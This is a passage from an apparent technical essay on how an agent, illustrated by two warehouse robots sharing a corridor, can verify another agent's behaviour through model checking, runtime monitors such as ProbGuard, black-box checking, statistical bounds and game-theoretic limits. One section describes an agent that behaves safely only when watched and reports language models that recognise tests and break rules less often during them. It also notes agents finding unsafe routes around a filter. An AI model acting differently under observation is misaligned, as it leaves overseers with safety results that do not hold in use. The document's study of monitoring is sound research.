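Akintunde and colleagues come closer to A's situation. In their definition, A trusts B with a task if A can verify that B is able to do it, has the knowledge it needs and intends to do it. They argue that this is better than relying on B's record alone, since a delivery vehicle that has always arrived may now have a low battery. But in the interpreted systems they use, no agent can observe another's local state, and B's might well include its battery level. They also acknowledge that finding out what an AI system intends is an open problem. A could run the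 same software as the designer, but it would have to write its own description of B.

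## Agents that run the check themselves

A doesn't need to describe B from scratch if the two are about to follow an existing written procedure. Auctions and travel-agent bookings, for example, have rules about who sends what to whom. Osman and Robertson (2007), in *Dynamic Verification of Trust in Distributed Open Systems*, proposed that agents run a model checker on such a procedure before they agree to take part. Osman's 2008 thesis sets out the method in full.

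### Checking a procedure before joining it

Osman's checker takes four kinds of input:

- The interaction model lists the roles in the procedure, such as auctioneer and bidder, and fixes which messages each role may send and when. All the participants share it.
- Deontic constraints state what a participant must do, may do or must not do. A bidder might declare that it cannot pay through PayPal.
- Trust rules state which agents and which procedures the checking agent will accept, and on what conditions.
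- Temporal properties state anything else the agent wants to be sure of, such as that a receipt follows every payment.

This list does not include B's beliefs, desires or intentions. Osman argues that these are private and usually implicit in B's code, where A's checker probably couldn't read them.

The checker first turns every constraint into a temporal property. "B must pay" becomes "in every run, B pays at some time", "B may pay" becomes "in at least one run, B pays", and "B must not pay" becomes "in no run does B pay". It then tests one property at a time, starting from the first state of the procedure. If that state is not enough to determine whether the property holds, the checker works out which states can come next and tests the property there. It stores each result in a table, so a loop in the procedure cannot make it run forever. The program is less than 200 lines long, although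 it relies on an existing logic-programming system for the table.

The check returns only yes or no, without a counterexample, because Osman assumes that an agent only wants to know whether to join. Robot A would lose useful information this way, since in the corridor the counterexample pointed to A's doubtful belief about B's patience.

Osman's main example is an auction in which each bidder submits one sealed bid and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A participant may want to know whether these rules give bidders a reason to bid more or less than the item is worth to them. The checker tests this by comparing six cases. Suppose the item is worth 100 to one bidder.

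| Rival's bid | Bidder's own bid | Winner pays second-highest bid | Winner pays own bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 (honest) | wins, pays 80 | wins, pays 100 |
| 80 | 90 | wins, pays 80 | wins, pays 90 |
| 80 | 70 | loses | loses |
| 120 | 100 (honest) | loses | loses |
| 120 | 110 | loses | loses |
| 120 | 130 | wins, pays 120 | wins, pays 130 |

Under Osman's rules, a bidder gains nothing by bidding dishonestly. Bidding 90 saves nothing, and bidding 130 means paying 120 for something worth 100. If winners paid their own bids, bidding 90 would save 10, and the auction would fail the test. Two bidders are enough for this check because only the highest rival bid matters. For other procedures, someone has to work out how many participants the check needs, which Osman says is not always easy.

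The result is about the rules of the auction. Osman does not try to verify that a bidder will bid honestly, arguing that nobody can predict how agents will act.

### What B has declared

Some of Osman's rules are about particular participants. One bidder trusts an auctioneer only if it has more than 50 ratings, with over 70% positive overall and over 90% positive among the latest 20. If an auctioneer falls short, the checker looks for a run in which that auctioneer takes any action. Every auction needs an auctioneer, so the checker finds such a run and the bidder stays away. The judgement that the auctioneer is untrustworthy comes entirely from the ratings, since the search establishes only that the auction depends on this auctioneer.

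The deontic constraints have a similar weakness, because the checker takes much of its information about the participants from their own declarations and does not test whether these are true. In another example, a hotel directory declares that it answers only members of a student travel association. The checker can then reject a booking that pairs this directory with a travel agent who is not a member, avoiding a failed transaction. In the corridor, B could declare that it must wait whenever another robot has announced that it is inside. The check would then succeed for a procedure in which A announces itself first. But if B's manufacturer had left the low-battery routine out of the declaration, B would still drive in when its battery ran low.

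The method's great advantage is speed. Osman measured these times on a 2 GHz processor of the period.

| Procedure | What the agent checks | Seconds | Megabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | Payment brings a receipt or a reason for refusal | 0.064 | 2.8 |
| Auction | The procedure never gets stuck | 0.017 | 1.3 |
| Auction | Bidders gain nothing by dishonest bids | 0.204 | 14.1 |
| Auction | The auctioneer's ratings are good enough | 0.010 | 0.9 |
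| Flood rescue | The requested work fits the agent's time limit | 1.608 | 91.9 |
| Flood rescue | Every request brings back a result | 1.772 | 169.1 |

Designers' tools can take minutes or hours because they search the agents' own programs. Osman's checker searches a short public procedure, which has far fewer possible runs. In the flood example, an agent even pauses one procedure to check another. It has agreed to move people to safety and needs a route. It considers a procedure for asking other agents, but rejects it because it stops asking after one answer and the agent wants several to compare, so it consults a route service instead.

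People still have to write the properties, and a property written for one auction may fail on another that differs only in how its messages are worded. Osman hoped that agents would eventually adapt properties themselves. Language models are candidates for this work, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. If a property is mistranslated, an agent can check it correctly and still not learn whether the intended property holds.

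### Learning the model from behaviour

Even if B declares nothing, A can watch what it does. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that builds its model from such observations. One of their examples is a household robot, run by a language model, that puts water on to boil and then goes to help carry in the groceries. The safety rule is that the robot must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard works in four steps:

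1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no statements that matter for safety, such as "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed". Each moment of a recorded run then becomes one combination of answers. Three statements give at most eight states.
2. The program counts how often each state follows each other state, which gives a Markov chain. In the example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 steps it took from the state "stove off, robot in kitchen", so that transition has a probability of about 0.17. ProbGuard normally also adds 1 to the count of every transition that is physically possible, so that a step it has never seen does not get a probability of zero.
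3. The model checker PRISM calculates, for each state, the probability that a run starting there will never reach an unsafe state.
4. While the robot works, the monitor looks up this probability for the current state and intervenes if it is below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 and a probability of 0.86, it adds a warning to the language model's prompt that names the rule, the current state and the risky step. It can also halt the robot.

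Some rules have deadlines, but a Markov chain doesn't track elapsed time. For example, one traffic law requires a car to move within ten seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. To handle this, ProbGuard runs a small countdown machine alongside the chain. The countdown starts when the conditions are met, stops if the car moves, and ends in a "violation" state if time runs out. The law then becomes an ordinary safety property, which holds if the car never reaches that state.

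Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on the Apollo driving simulator, where a mixture of neural networks and hand-written rules drives the car. In seven scenarios the car eventually broke a traffic law or crashed. ProbGuard gave some warning in all seven, but how much depended on the threshold. The last column shows how often it raised the alarm in runs where nothing went wrong.

| Threshold | Shortest warning (seconds) | Average warning | Longest warning | False alarms |
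|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 7.0 | 15.84 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 9.2 | 23.02 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 18.4 | 38.66 | 100% |

At the threshold that gave the 38.66-second warning, the monitor also raised the alarm in every safe run, so an alarm did not show whether the car was in danger. Only the 0.3 threshold looks usable. At that threshold, three of the seven warnings came less than a second ahead, and one came only 0.01 seconds ahead, less than the roughly 0.1 seconds the monitor needs for its calculation. ProbGuard also did not clearly beat REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close a car is to breaking a rule. Compared with ProbGuard at 0.3, REDriver at its strictest setting warned earlier in three scenarios, later in two and at the same time in two.

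The household results are more encouraging. The robot ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and did something unsafe in two out of five runs when nobody monitored it.

| Monitor's response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt the robot | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt the robot | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt the robot | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
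| Halt the robot | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Add a warning to the prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Halting at a threshold of 0.9 nearly eliminates unsafe runs, mostly because the robot gets little done. Issuing a warning at 0.9 leads to fewer unsafe runs than halting at 0.5 and lets the robot get more done, so the language model could evidently use the information about what was about to go wrong.

Dantas and colleagues cite the warning result in their survey and call runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety on language-model agents. They also give most of the field's main findings the lowest grade for certainty, since each rests on one or two studies. In one study they describe, a filter stopped 94% of unsafe actions by agents that carry out transactions, but the agents found other unsafe ways to proceed. In most settings, the agents finished fewer than one task in twenty both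 safely and correctly.

ProbGuard is a separate program that watches an agent, but its method needs only a sequence of observed states, so A could in principle run it on B without access to B's program. Collecting data would be harder for A than for Wang and colleagues, who could run a task thirty times, because A has to wait for B to turn up. A also cannot write a warning into B's prompt, so when the probability is too low, A can only change its own plans.

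The chain describes behaviour but not beliefs. "Stove on, robot in the hall" is the same state whether the robot has forgotten the stove or is on its way back to turn it off. The chain also stays fixed once monitoring starts. AgentGuard, a similar monitor for language-model agents, learns its model while the agent is working. That would suit A better if B's manufacturer updated B's software, although a model learned this way is based on little data at first.

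### The corridor as a Markov chain

Suppose A has a log of what B did next on each of 50 occasions when B was at the corridor door and another robot was inside.

| What B did next | Observations | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed at the door | 10 | 0.20 |
| Left by another route | 36 | 0.72 |
| Entered | 4 | 0.08 |

The property "B never enters while another robot is inside" is plainly false, since B has done so four times. A can still ask how likely B is to do it this time. Let *h* be the probability that B, now at the door, ever enters while A is inside. B may enter at the next moment, with probability 0.08, or it may stay, with probability 0.20, and then face the same choice again. So

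*h* = 0.08 + 0.20*h*, which gives *h* = 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.10.

The counts give the same answer directly. Staying only postpones the choice, so only the 40 observations in which B left or entered matter. B entered in 4 of them, so the probability of remaining safe is 0.90. A drives in if its threshold is 0.85 and waits if it is 0.95. Adding 1 to each count, as ProbGuard does, changes *h* to 5/42, or about 0.12, and A still drives in at the 0.85 threshold. The next section discusses how far these estimates could be from the truth after only 50 observations.

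The calculation assumes that B's next move at the door doesn't depend on whether it has already waited there. Suppose A's log shows that B arrived at the door 40 times, left at once 30 times and stayed 10 times. After staying for a moment, it left 6 times and entered 4 times. The totals are the same as before, and so is the probability that B will enter when it has just arrived: 10/40 × 4/10 = 0.10. But once B has waited, the probability that it will enter is 0.40, so the probability of staying safe is only 0.60 and A should not drive in. A will discover this only if "B has already waited" is one of its yes-or-no statements. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in ProbGuard, whose predictions go wrong if the agent's behaviour depends on something in its history that the states leave out.

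The chain also does not show why the four entries happened, because different causes would produce the same counts. If B's sensor missed the robot inside, A could make itself safer by switching on its lights. If B saw the robot but gave up waiting, lights would not help, but a quicker crossing might.

### Inferring a teammate's plan

Kaminka and Tambe (2011), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, gave agents a model that includes reasons, in the form of plans. Their work grew out of failures among simulated helicopter pilots. In one mission, three helicopters were to fly to a point where two attackers would land while a scout went ahead. One attacker's sensor failed to detect the point, so that attacker flew on with the scout. In another mission, an attacker never received the message to advance and stayed behind indefinitely. Each pilot assumed the others were following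 the same plan because it had received no message to the contrary. People watching the simulation usually noticed quickly that something was wrong.

Kaminka and Tambe's solution uses a library of plans arranged as a tree, from the whole mission at the top to single manoeuvres at the bottom. A monitoring pilot watches a teammate and marks every branch that would explain the teammate's actions. It then compares the teammate's apparent plan with the one the team should be sharing. In the first failure, the attacker that landed is following the plan "wait at the point". The scout flies forward under this plan, but it would also fly forward under the previous plan, "fly the route", so watching the scout doesn't show which of the two plans it is following. An attacker waiting at the point should be on the ground, so the other attacker, which is still in the air, must be following a different plan.

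Kaminka and Tambe prove that a single central monitor can guarantee either that all its alarms are genuine or that it misses no disagreement, but not both. Such a monitor must also watch the whole team and keep track of several possible explanations for what each member is doing. Kaminka and Tambe also prove that team members who monitor each other can have both guarantees with a simpler method. Each member needs only one explanation of a teammate's behaviour, which may even be wrong, and needs to watch only certain key teammates. It helps that each member knows its own plan for certain, whereas a central monitor has to infer everyone's.

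The guarantees cover disagreement about the current plan. If all three pilots agree on a plan that takes them to the wrong place, this monitoring raises no alarm. It also does not search ahead through a plan's possible outcomes. Kaminka and Tambe extend their results for the central monitor to mutual exclusion, which A and B need in the corridor. However, a monitor needs a library of the other agent's plans. Teammates from one designer can share such a library, but A has none for a robot from another company.

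### Simulating the others before moving

*Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018) describes a robot that looks ahead as it crosses a narrow corridor. Several other robots wander about at random, standing in for people looking at their phones. About twice a second, the robot considers 18 points it could head for. For each one, it simulates its own movement and that of the other robots, including how they would react to the walls and to each other. It heavily penalises any option that would bring another robot within 22 centimetres. From the rest, it picks the one that best combines progress with staying on the direct path.

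This resembles a model check, but it covers far fewer runs. Each simulation assumes that the robot sticks with one option, which keeps the computation small enough to finish in time. A model checker would also follow runs in which the robot changes course halfway or a wandering robot turns left instead of right.

The robot's models of its neighbours are much better than any A could expect to have. The designers wrote them by hand, and the simulated robots run the same control code as the real ones. The neighbours don't model other agents, which also makes them easier to predict. Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* reports that when two robots simulate each other, they sometimes get into the side-stepping "dance" of two people who meet on a pavement. In *Experiments in artificial theory of mind*, Winfield (2018) presents the design as a version of simulation theory but concedes that it "falls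 far short of a full artificial theory of mind".

### Who checks, and with what model

| System | Who runs the check | Where the model comes from | Mental states in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osman's checker | A participant, before joining | A shared procedure, with declarations and ratings | None |
| ProbGuard | A separate monitor | Runs recorded in advance | None |
| AgentGuard | A separate monitor | Behaviour observed while the agent works | None |
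| Kaminka and Tambe's pilots | Team members or a central monitor | A designer's plan library, matched to behaviour | Plans, and some beliefs |
| The corridor robot of 2018 | The robot itself, before each move | Hand-written copies of the other robots | None |

None of these systems gives A a model of a stranger's beliefs that it has learned by watching and can search exhaustively. A could get closer by combining two of them. If it inferred B's plan as the helicopter pilots do, it could add "B is heading for the loading bay" to the yes-or-no statements that define the states of its Markov chain. A model checker could handle the larger chain just as easily. But the counts would depend on A inferring the right plan each time it saw B at the door, and A would have fewer observations for each state.

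## What a result about the model says about the real agent

Suppose A has built a model of B and the check succeeds. To reach a conclusion about the robot itself, A has to argue as follows:

1. A's model of B satisfies the property.
2. If the model satisfies this property, so does B.
3. Therefore B satisfies the property.

The model checker establishes only the first line. The second line is a version of what Sifakis called faithfulness, and A needs a separate reason to believe it. How much A can conclude about B depends on how good that reason is.

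### A model that allows everything B can do

The best reason to apply the result to B would be that the model contains every run B can produce, and perhaps some that it can't. Such a model is called an over-approximation. If the checker searches all of the model's runs and none ends in a clash, none of B's does either.

Engineers usually build over-approximations by simplifying a design they already have. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) sorts the states of a program into groups and draws an arrow from one group to another whenever any state in the first has an arrow to any state in the second. The simplified model can therefore follow every step of the original. The paper proves that a property of all runs, such as a "never" property, carries over from the simplified model to the original, provided that no group contains states that differ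 on a fact that appears in the property. Statements about what B *could* do don't carry over, since a run that takes B to the loading bay may exist only in the simplified model.

Counterexamples found in the model may not hold for the real agent either. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If the model merges green and yellow into one state, "go", that state must have a transition to itself, because green leads to yellow. The simplified light can then stay on "go" forever, which violates the property that the light always turns red again. The real light cannot do this, so the counterexample is spurious.

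Their program tries to retrace each counterexample in the original design. If this fails, the program splits the group where it failed (here, back into green and yellow) and runs the check again. On a Fujitsu chip design that was too large for two versions of an ordinary model checker, the program simplified 144 variables, refined the model three times and found a subtle error.

A has no design to start from, and its log records only what B has done. If A draws an arrow for each step in the log, the model leaves out everything B can do but hasn't done, such as driving to the charger through an occupied corridor. However long A watches B, it can't prove that an arrow doesn't belong in the model, even though seeing a step once is enough to prove that its arrow does.

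To be safe, A could add arrows until its model lets B do anything at any moment. That model over-approximates every possible robot, but it always fails the check because it includes the clash. Limiting the model to what B can physically do is more useful. Suppose B's top speed is 2 metres per second, B is 30 metres from the entrance, and A needs ten seconds to cross. B needs at least fifteen seconds to arrive, so this crossing is safe whatever B believes or wants. But once B is within 20 metres, A can no longer rely on this argument and has to predict what B will choose to do.

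### A model that is statistically close to B

A can instead aim for a model whose probabilities are close to B's. Suppose *p* is the true probability that B enters while A is inside, and *p̂* is A's estimate. A PAC bound ("probably approximately correct") guarantees that

Pr(|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

ε is the error A will accept, and 1 − δ is the confidence it requires. If many checking agents each collected a log of the same length, at least a fraction 1 − δ of them would estimate *p* to within ε. A standard result is that *n* independent observations are enough if *n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), whatever the value of *p*. The table applies this formula with 95% confidence.

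| Acceptable error | Observations needed | Time at one a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 47 | 7 weeks |
| 0.10 | 185 | 6 months |
| 0.05 | 738 | 2 years |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 50 years |

A estimated the risk in the corridor at 0.10, from 4 entries in 40 observations. The 95% interval for that risk is about 0.03 to 0.24, so the interval for the probability that A stays safe is about 0.76 to 0.97. If A drove in with a threshold of 0.85, the true probability may well have been below it.

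Choosing between two definite hypotheses takes less data. In the earlier example, A had to determine whether a late B waits 33% or 59% of the time. A would need about 40 observations of a late B at an occupied corridor to reduce its chance of choosing wrongly to roughly 5%. But if B is late only one day in ten, collecting these observations takes over a year.

Very small risks take much longer to bound, even if nothing goes wrong. If B enters with probability *p* on each occasion, the chance of *n* clean occasions in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For *p* = 0.001, this falls to 5% after about 3,000 occasions. A therefore needs about 3,000 clean observations to be 95% confident that the risk is at most 0.1%, which takes over eight years at one a day. In general, *n* clean observations put the 95% upper limit at about 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and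 Lippman-Hand.

Drug safety specialists apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule can make these effects seem more common than they are. Likewise, 40 clean observations of B give an upper limit of 7.5% on its risk, even if the true risk is zero.

Wang and colleagues gave ProbGuard, the monitor that learns a Markov chain from recorded runs, 30 runs for each driving scenario, well short of these numbers. They calculate that an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence would take between 185 and 1,016 runs for a single property. By the formula above, 30 runs guarantee an error of no more than about 0.25. They chose the small number to test whether the warnings would be useful with realistic amounts of data, and they don't claim to have certified the models.

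A stronger guarantee would cover every property in a temporal logic at once. For the household robot, this would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs. It is not achievable for the car, because the car stays in the same state from one moment to the next with a probability above 99.9%.

The corridor example shows why this persistence matters. Suppose A records B's position ten times a second while B is at the door. From one record to the next, B stays with probability 0.999, leaves with probability 0.0009 and enters with probability 0.0001. The chance that B eventually enters is 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.0009), or 0.10. If A overestimates the probability of entering by 0.0001, its estimate of that chance rises to 0.0002 / 0.0011, or 0.18. Nearly all of A's records show B standing still, and A cannot learn from those whether B will leave or enter. In the driving models, Wang and colleagues found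 that this effect multiplies the required sample by more than 10<sup>14</sup>.

### Testing and learning by turns

So far A has only watched B. If it can also experiment, it can find out directly whether a counterexample is spurious. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999), in *Black Box Checking*, combined learning, model checking and testing in a method for systems whose internal structure is unknown:

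1. A sends B sequences of signals, records the responses and builds a small model that fits them.
2. A checks the model. If it finds a counterexample, it tries the same signals on B. If B breaks the rule too, A has found a real fault. If B doesn't, A corrects the model and checks it again.
3. If the model passes, A tries further sequences on B to look for a response that the model gets wrong. If it finds one, it corrects the model and returns to step 2.
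4. If A finds no mismatch after enough tests to rule out every other machine up to an assumed maximum size, it concludes that B has the property.

The last step can take a very long time. Peled and colleagues show this with machines that work like combination locks. In each state, one signal moves the machine a step forward and every other signal sends it back to the start, so only the complete code brings it to the state where the fault occurs. Suppose B accepts four signals, and a code of ten signals puts it into a maintenance mode in which it ignores other robots. A can't rule out this mode without trying all 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible codes, because B responds exactly as a harmless robot would until it receives the right one. At ten seconds per code, trying them all takes about four months.

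Each state that A adds to its assumed maximum size for B multiplies this work by the number of signals. If the maximum is too low, the guarantee doesn't hold, and if it is too high, the tests take too long to finish. Without a maximum, A can run the method for as long as it has time, but it can conclude only that B either has the property or has more than a certain number of states.

Peled and colleagues call combination locks pathological, and prove that in almost all randomly constructed machines the method finds a fault fairly quickly if there is one. But robots aren't constructed randomly, and a manufacturer that protects a maintenance mode with a code has deliberately built a combination lock. The result also covers only finding a fault, and ruling out every larger machine remains exponentially hard.

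Recent experiments show the same difference between finding faults and ruling them out. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, tested the method on 77 models of real network software and machine controllers, which contained 310 known violations. In 50 runs of each experiment with different random choices, the method found 304 of the violations at least once and an average of 278 per run. Where the whole system could be learned, checking each intermediate model found a violation with about 3% of the queries that full learning needed. For one controller with 3,966 states, models with about 14 states were enough to reveal five violations.

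The savings mostly disappeared when the method had to finish its search on systems that satisfied at least one of their properties, where it needed 92% as many queries as full learning. Pellen and colleagues also ended the search once the learned model matched the benchmark, because their tester would otherwise have run forever. They could do this because they had the correct model to compare with, which A lacks.

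A would also have trouble meeting the method's other conditions. B must always respond the same way to the same signals from the same state, which a robot that runs on a language model may not do. A must be able to return B to its starting state before each new sequence, but it cannot erase B's memory of earlier encounters. A must also control every input that affects B's behavior, and it cannot control B's battery level.

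### What more data of the same kind cannot fix

A longer log makes A's estimates more precise, but it doesn't help if the log doesn't reflect how B behaves now. For example, if the manufacturer updates B's software overnight, 3,000 clean observations describe only the old version. The PAC bound still holds for that version, but A can't tell from the calculation that B has changed.

A's model may also leave out something that affects B's behaviour, such as the low-battery routine. Suppose this routine sends B into the corridor on 1% of its visits, and B waits on all the others. With enough data, A will correctly estimate the overall risk at 1%. But when B's battery light is flashing, the risk is 100%, and A will still put it at 1% because its model leaves out battery level. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not cover a poor choice of states.

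The hardest case is a B that acts differently when it believes someone is watching. Suppose B waits whenever it sees a camera pointing at it. A can record B only with its camera, so A's log always shows B waiting. But when A drives into the corridor, its camera faces forward, away from B, and B follows it in. Collecting more data makes the problem worse, because A becomes more confident in a conclusion that holds only while A is watching.

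Researchers have similarly found that some recent language models write in their reasoning that a scenario is probably a test, and that these models tend to break rules less often when they do. A model may simply have learned to be more careful in situations that look like tests, without planning to deceive anyone. Either way, the test results make the model look safer than it will be in use.

### Using a model that may be wrong

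A can deal with a short log by using an interval model, which gives each probability as a range. The checker then calculates the worst case within those ranges. In the corridor, this is a 0.76 chance of staying safe, so A now waits if its threshold is 0.85. The ranges can quickly become too wide to be useful. If A has to cross twice and B's choices are independent, the chance of staying safe both times is between 0.58 and 0.94. The intervals also don't account for changes in B or facts missing from the model, because A calculates the intervals from the same log.

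To detect changes, A can keep comparing B's behaviour with the model. If the risk is really 0.10, there is less than a 1% chance that B will enter on three or more of its next five visits. If that happens, A should suspect that B has changed and stop relying on the old log. But A has to see several entries before it can notice a change, so it should learn from other robots' crossings as well as its own.

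A can also monitor B during the crossing. Dantas and colleagues point out that runtime monitors for language-model agents give guarantees only for single steps or short periods. That may be enough in the corridor, where A can use B's position and top speed to check several times a second whether B could reach the entrance before A is out. But a warning is useful only if A still has time to reverse or signal.

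A can also learn from a surprise what its model lacks. In later work, Peled and Yannakakis considered models that do not match the real system, because of modelling errors or recent changes, and used verification results to help learn the necessary updates. If B drives in with its battery light flashing, A can split the state "B at the door" into one state for a low battery and one for a normal battery, much as Clarke and colleagues' program splits "go" into green and yellow. Their program can find exactly where the simplified model went wrong because it has the original design. A has to guess whether B drove in because of the battery, the time of day or something else, and it can make the split only after B has driven in once.

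If B behaves better when watched, A needs observations that B doesn't know about. The warehouse's records might show how often B entered an occupied corridor when no robot had a camera on it. If this rate is clearly higher than the one in A's log, A should use the higher rate. If the two rates are similar, A has some evidence that being watched doesn't change B's behavior, as long as B didn't know about the records.

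## When each agent is modelling the other

The B that waits whenever it sees a camera doesn't need to know what A is thinking. A more capable B could build its own model of A, predict the result of A's check, and act on that prediction.

Game theorists illustrate the difficulty with a game called matching pennies. A and B each lay down a coin at the same moment, showing heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. Suppose B has alternated between tails and heads for ten rounds and has just played heads. A predicts tails, so it plans to play tails. If B can work this out, it will play heads and A's prediction will be wrong. A could anticipate this and switch to heads, but B could anticipate the switch. Whenever A predicts a definite move, B has a reason to play the opposite if it can reconstruct the prediction.

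The players can escape by randomising. If both play heads with probability one half, neither can gain by changing its strategy, and each can correctly predict the other's probabilities. Game theorists call such a combination of strategies a Nash equilibrium. It is less clear whether A and B would learn to play this way if they started knowing little about each other.

### Priors with a grain of truth

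Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, considered two players who repeat the same game forever and each know their own payoffs. A strategy is a complete rule for choosing a move after any history of play. Each player starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each strategy the other might be using, then updates it by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to its beliefs. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the strategy the other is really using. If both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, the players eventually predict the course of play accurately and come close to a Nash equilibrium.

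A can learn B's strategy even if it initially gives that strategy a very small probability. Suppose A gives 1% to "B always waits" and 99% to "B tosses a fair coin each time". If B always waits, A's probability for the true strategy rises to 91% after ten visits and 99% after fourteen. If A had started at zero, the probability would have stayed at zero after any number of visits.

The condition is hard to meet because B is also learning. B's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs about A, so A's prior has to cover strategies of that kind. A small set of strategies is sometimes enough, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each strategy in the set is to cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects one of these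 strategies does best by using one too.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that adding tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, to this set means that it no longer contains every best response. Once both players have defected, it may be worth cooperating once in case the other is playing tit-for-tat and will cooperate in return, but no strategy in the enlarged set does that. Adding the missing strategy may not help because, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each addition changes the other player's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may then be missing too. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set that already contains the best responses to beliefs about it.

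The theorem also depends on the game never ending. Sandroni and Werlang's *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* shows that in a long but finite game, the same condition does not guarantee anything close to equilibrium.

### Why rational players can fail to predict each other

Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) shows that in some games no prior would help. In their version of matching pennies, the loser buys the winner a snack that depends on which coins they played, so neither player knows exactly how much each outcome is worth to the other.

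Suppose B gets 1.02 for winning with heads, 1 for winning with tails and −1 for losing. If B expects A to play heads half the time, its expected payoff is 0.01 from heads and 0 from tails, so B plays heads for certain. B is willing to randomise only if it expects A to play heads with a probability of exactly 2.02/4.02, or about 50.25%. B's forecast depends only on its initial beliefs and the moves so far. After ten rounds there are 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible histories, so B can have at most that many different forecasts. If B's payoffs were drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that any of these forecasts would make heads and tails equally good for B would be zero.

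A is in the same position, so in every round both players choose a definite move. If both predicted well, each would foresee the other's move, and one of them would then want to switch. So at least one player must be predicting badly.

This argument covers players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young's theorem extends it to players who plan ahead, on these assumptions:

- Two players repeat a finite game in which one's gain is the other's loss, and every equilibrium requires both to mix all their moves.
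- Before play starts, chance adds a small amount to each payoff, drawn independently from a continuous range. Both players know how the amounts are drawn, but each sees only its own payoffs.
- The players see all past moves and learn about each other from nothing else.
- Each maximises its expected payoff exactly, and later rounds count for less than earlier ones.

If the added amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play does not approach equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of its forecasts falls to zero, which allows for occasional bad forecasts. The theorem holds for any priors and any way of learning from past moves.

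The proof starts by supposing that both players do learn to predict:

1. At some point there must be a long run of rounds in which both players' forecasts are very likely to be nearly right.
2. In these rounds neither player can expect to win much. Their payoffs add up to almost zero, and each can secure about zero by tossing a fair coin. If one expected a large gain, the other would foresee a large loss and toss the coin instead.
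3. Both players must therefore be randomising throughout. If A were almost sure to play heads, B would foresee it and expect a large gain, which step 2 rules out.
4. A rational player randomises only if its options are worth exactly the same. Compare playing heads throughout these rounds with playing tails throughout. If A's payoffs for heads rise while its forecasts stay the same, heads steadily gains on tails, so the two are equal at one value at most. The probability that chance picked that value is zero.

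The last step depends on exact maximisation. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* considers almost rational players who test their hypotheses about each other and replace those that fail. Such a player can randomise even when one move is slightly better, so step 4 doesn't apply to it. It also doesn't apply to the robots described earlier that choose better moves with higher probability.

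An outside observer may have an easier task than the players. Foster and Young note that the players' average behaviour can settle into a regular pattern, such as playing heads half the time, even if the players never learn to predict each other's next move.

Nachbar argued in 1997 that Kalai and Lehrer's condition is hard to meet. Suppose each player believes that the other tosses a biased coin and tries to estimate the bias. The best response to any estimate is almost always a definite move, which changes as the estimate changes. Neither player is tossing a coin, so both give zero probability to what the other is doing.

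Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise Nachbar's general result. In games like matching pennies, no set of strategies can meet four requirements at once:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The set still contains a strategy after a simple change, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every strategy that randomises, the set contains a deterministic one that only ever makes moves to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
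- Each player always has a nearly best response in the set.

### Beliefs that no model can contain

Brandenburger and Keisler (2006), in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, prove that no model can include every belief B could have about A if the players can describe beliefs in a rich enough language. In that case, A can't use such a model to avoid these problems.

Their proof uses belief in the earlier sense (truth in every state the agent considers possible) and also a stronger kind. An agent *assumes* a statement if the statement is true in every state the agent considers possible and in no others. If B considers possible exactly the states in which A is in the corridor, then B assumes that A is in the corridor. B also believes the weaker statement that A is in the corridor or at the charger, but doesn't assume it.

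Brandenburger and Keisler then consider the sentence "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is ..." In their formal version, Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong if, in every state she considers possible for Bob, he rules out her actual state. If the whole sentence is true, then in every state Ann considers possible for Bob, he considers possible exactly those states of hers in which she believes his assumption is wrong.

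- If Ann does believe Bob is wrong, her actual state is one of those he considers possible. He has not ruled it out, so she does not believe he is wrong.
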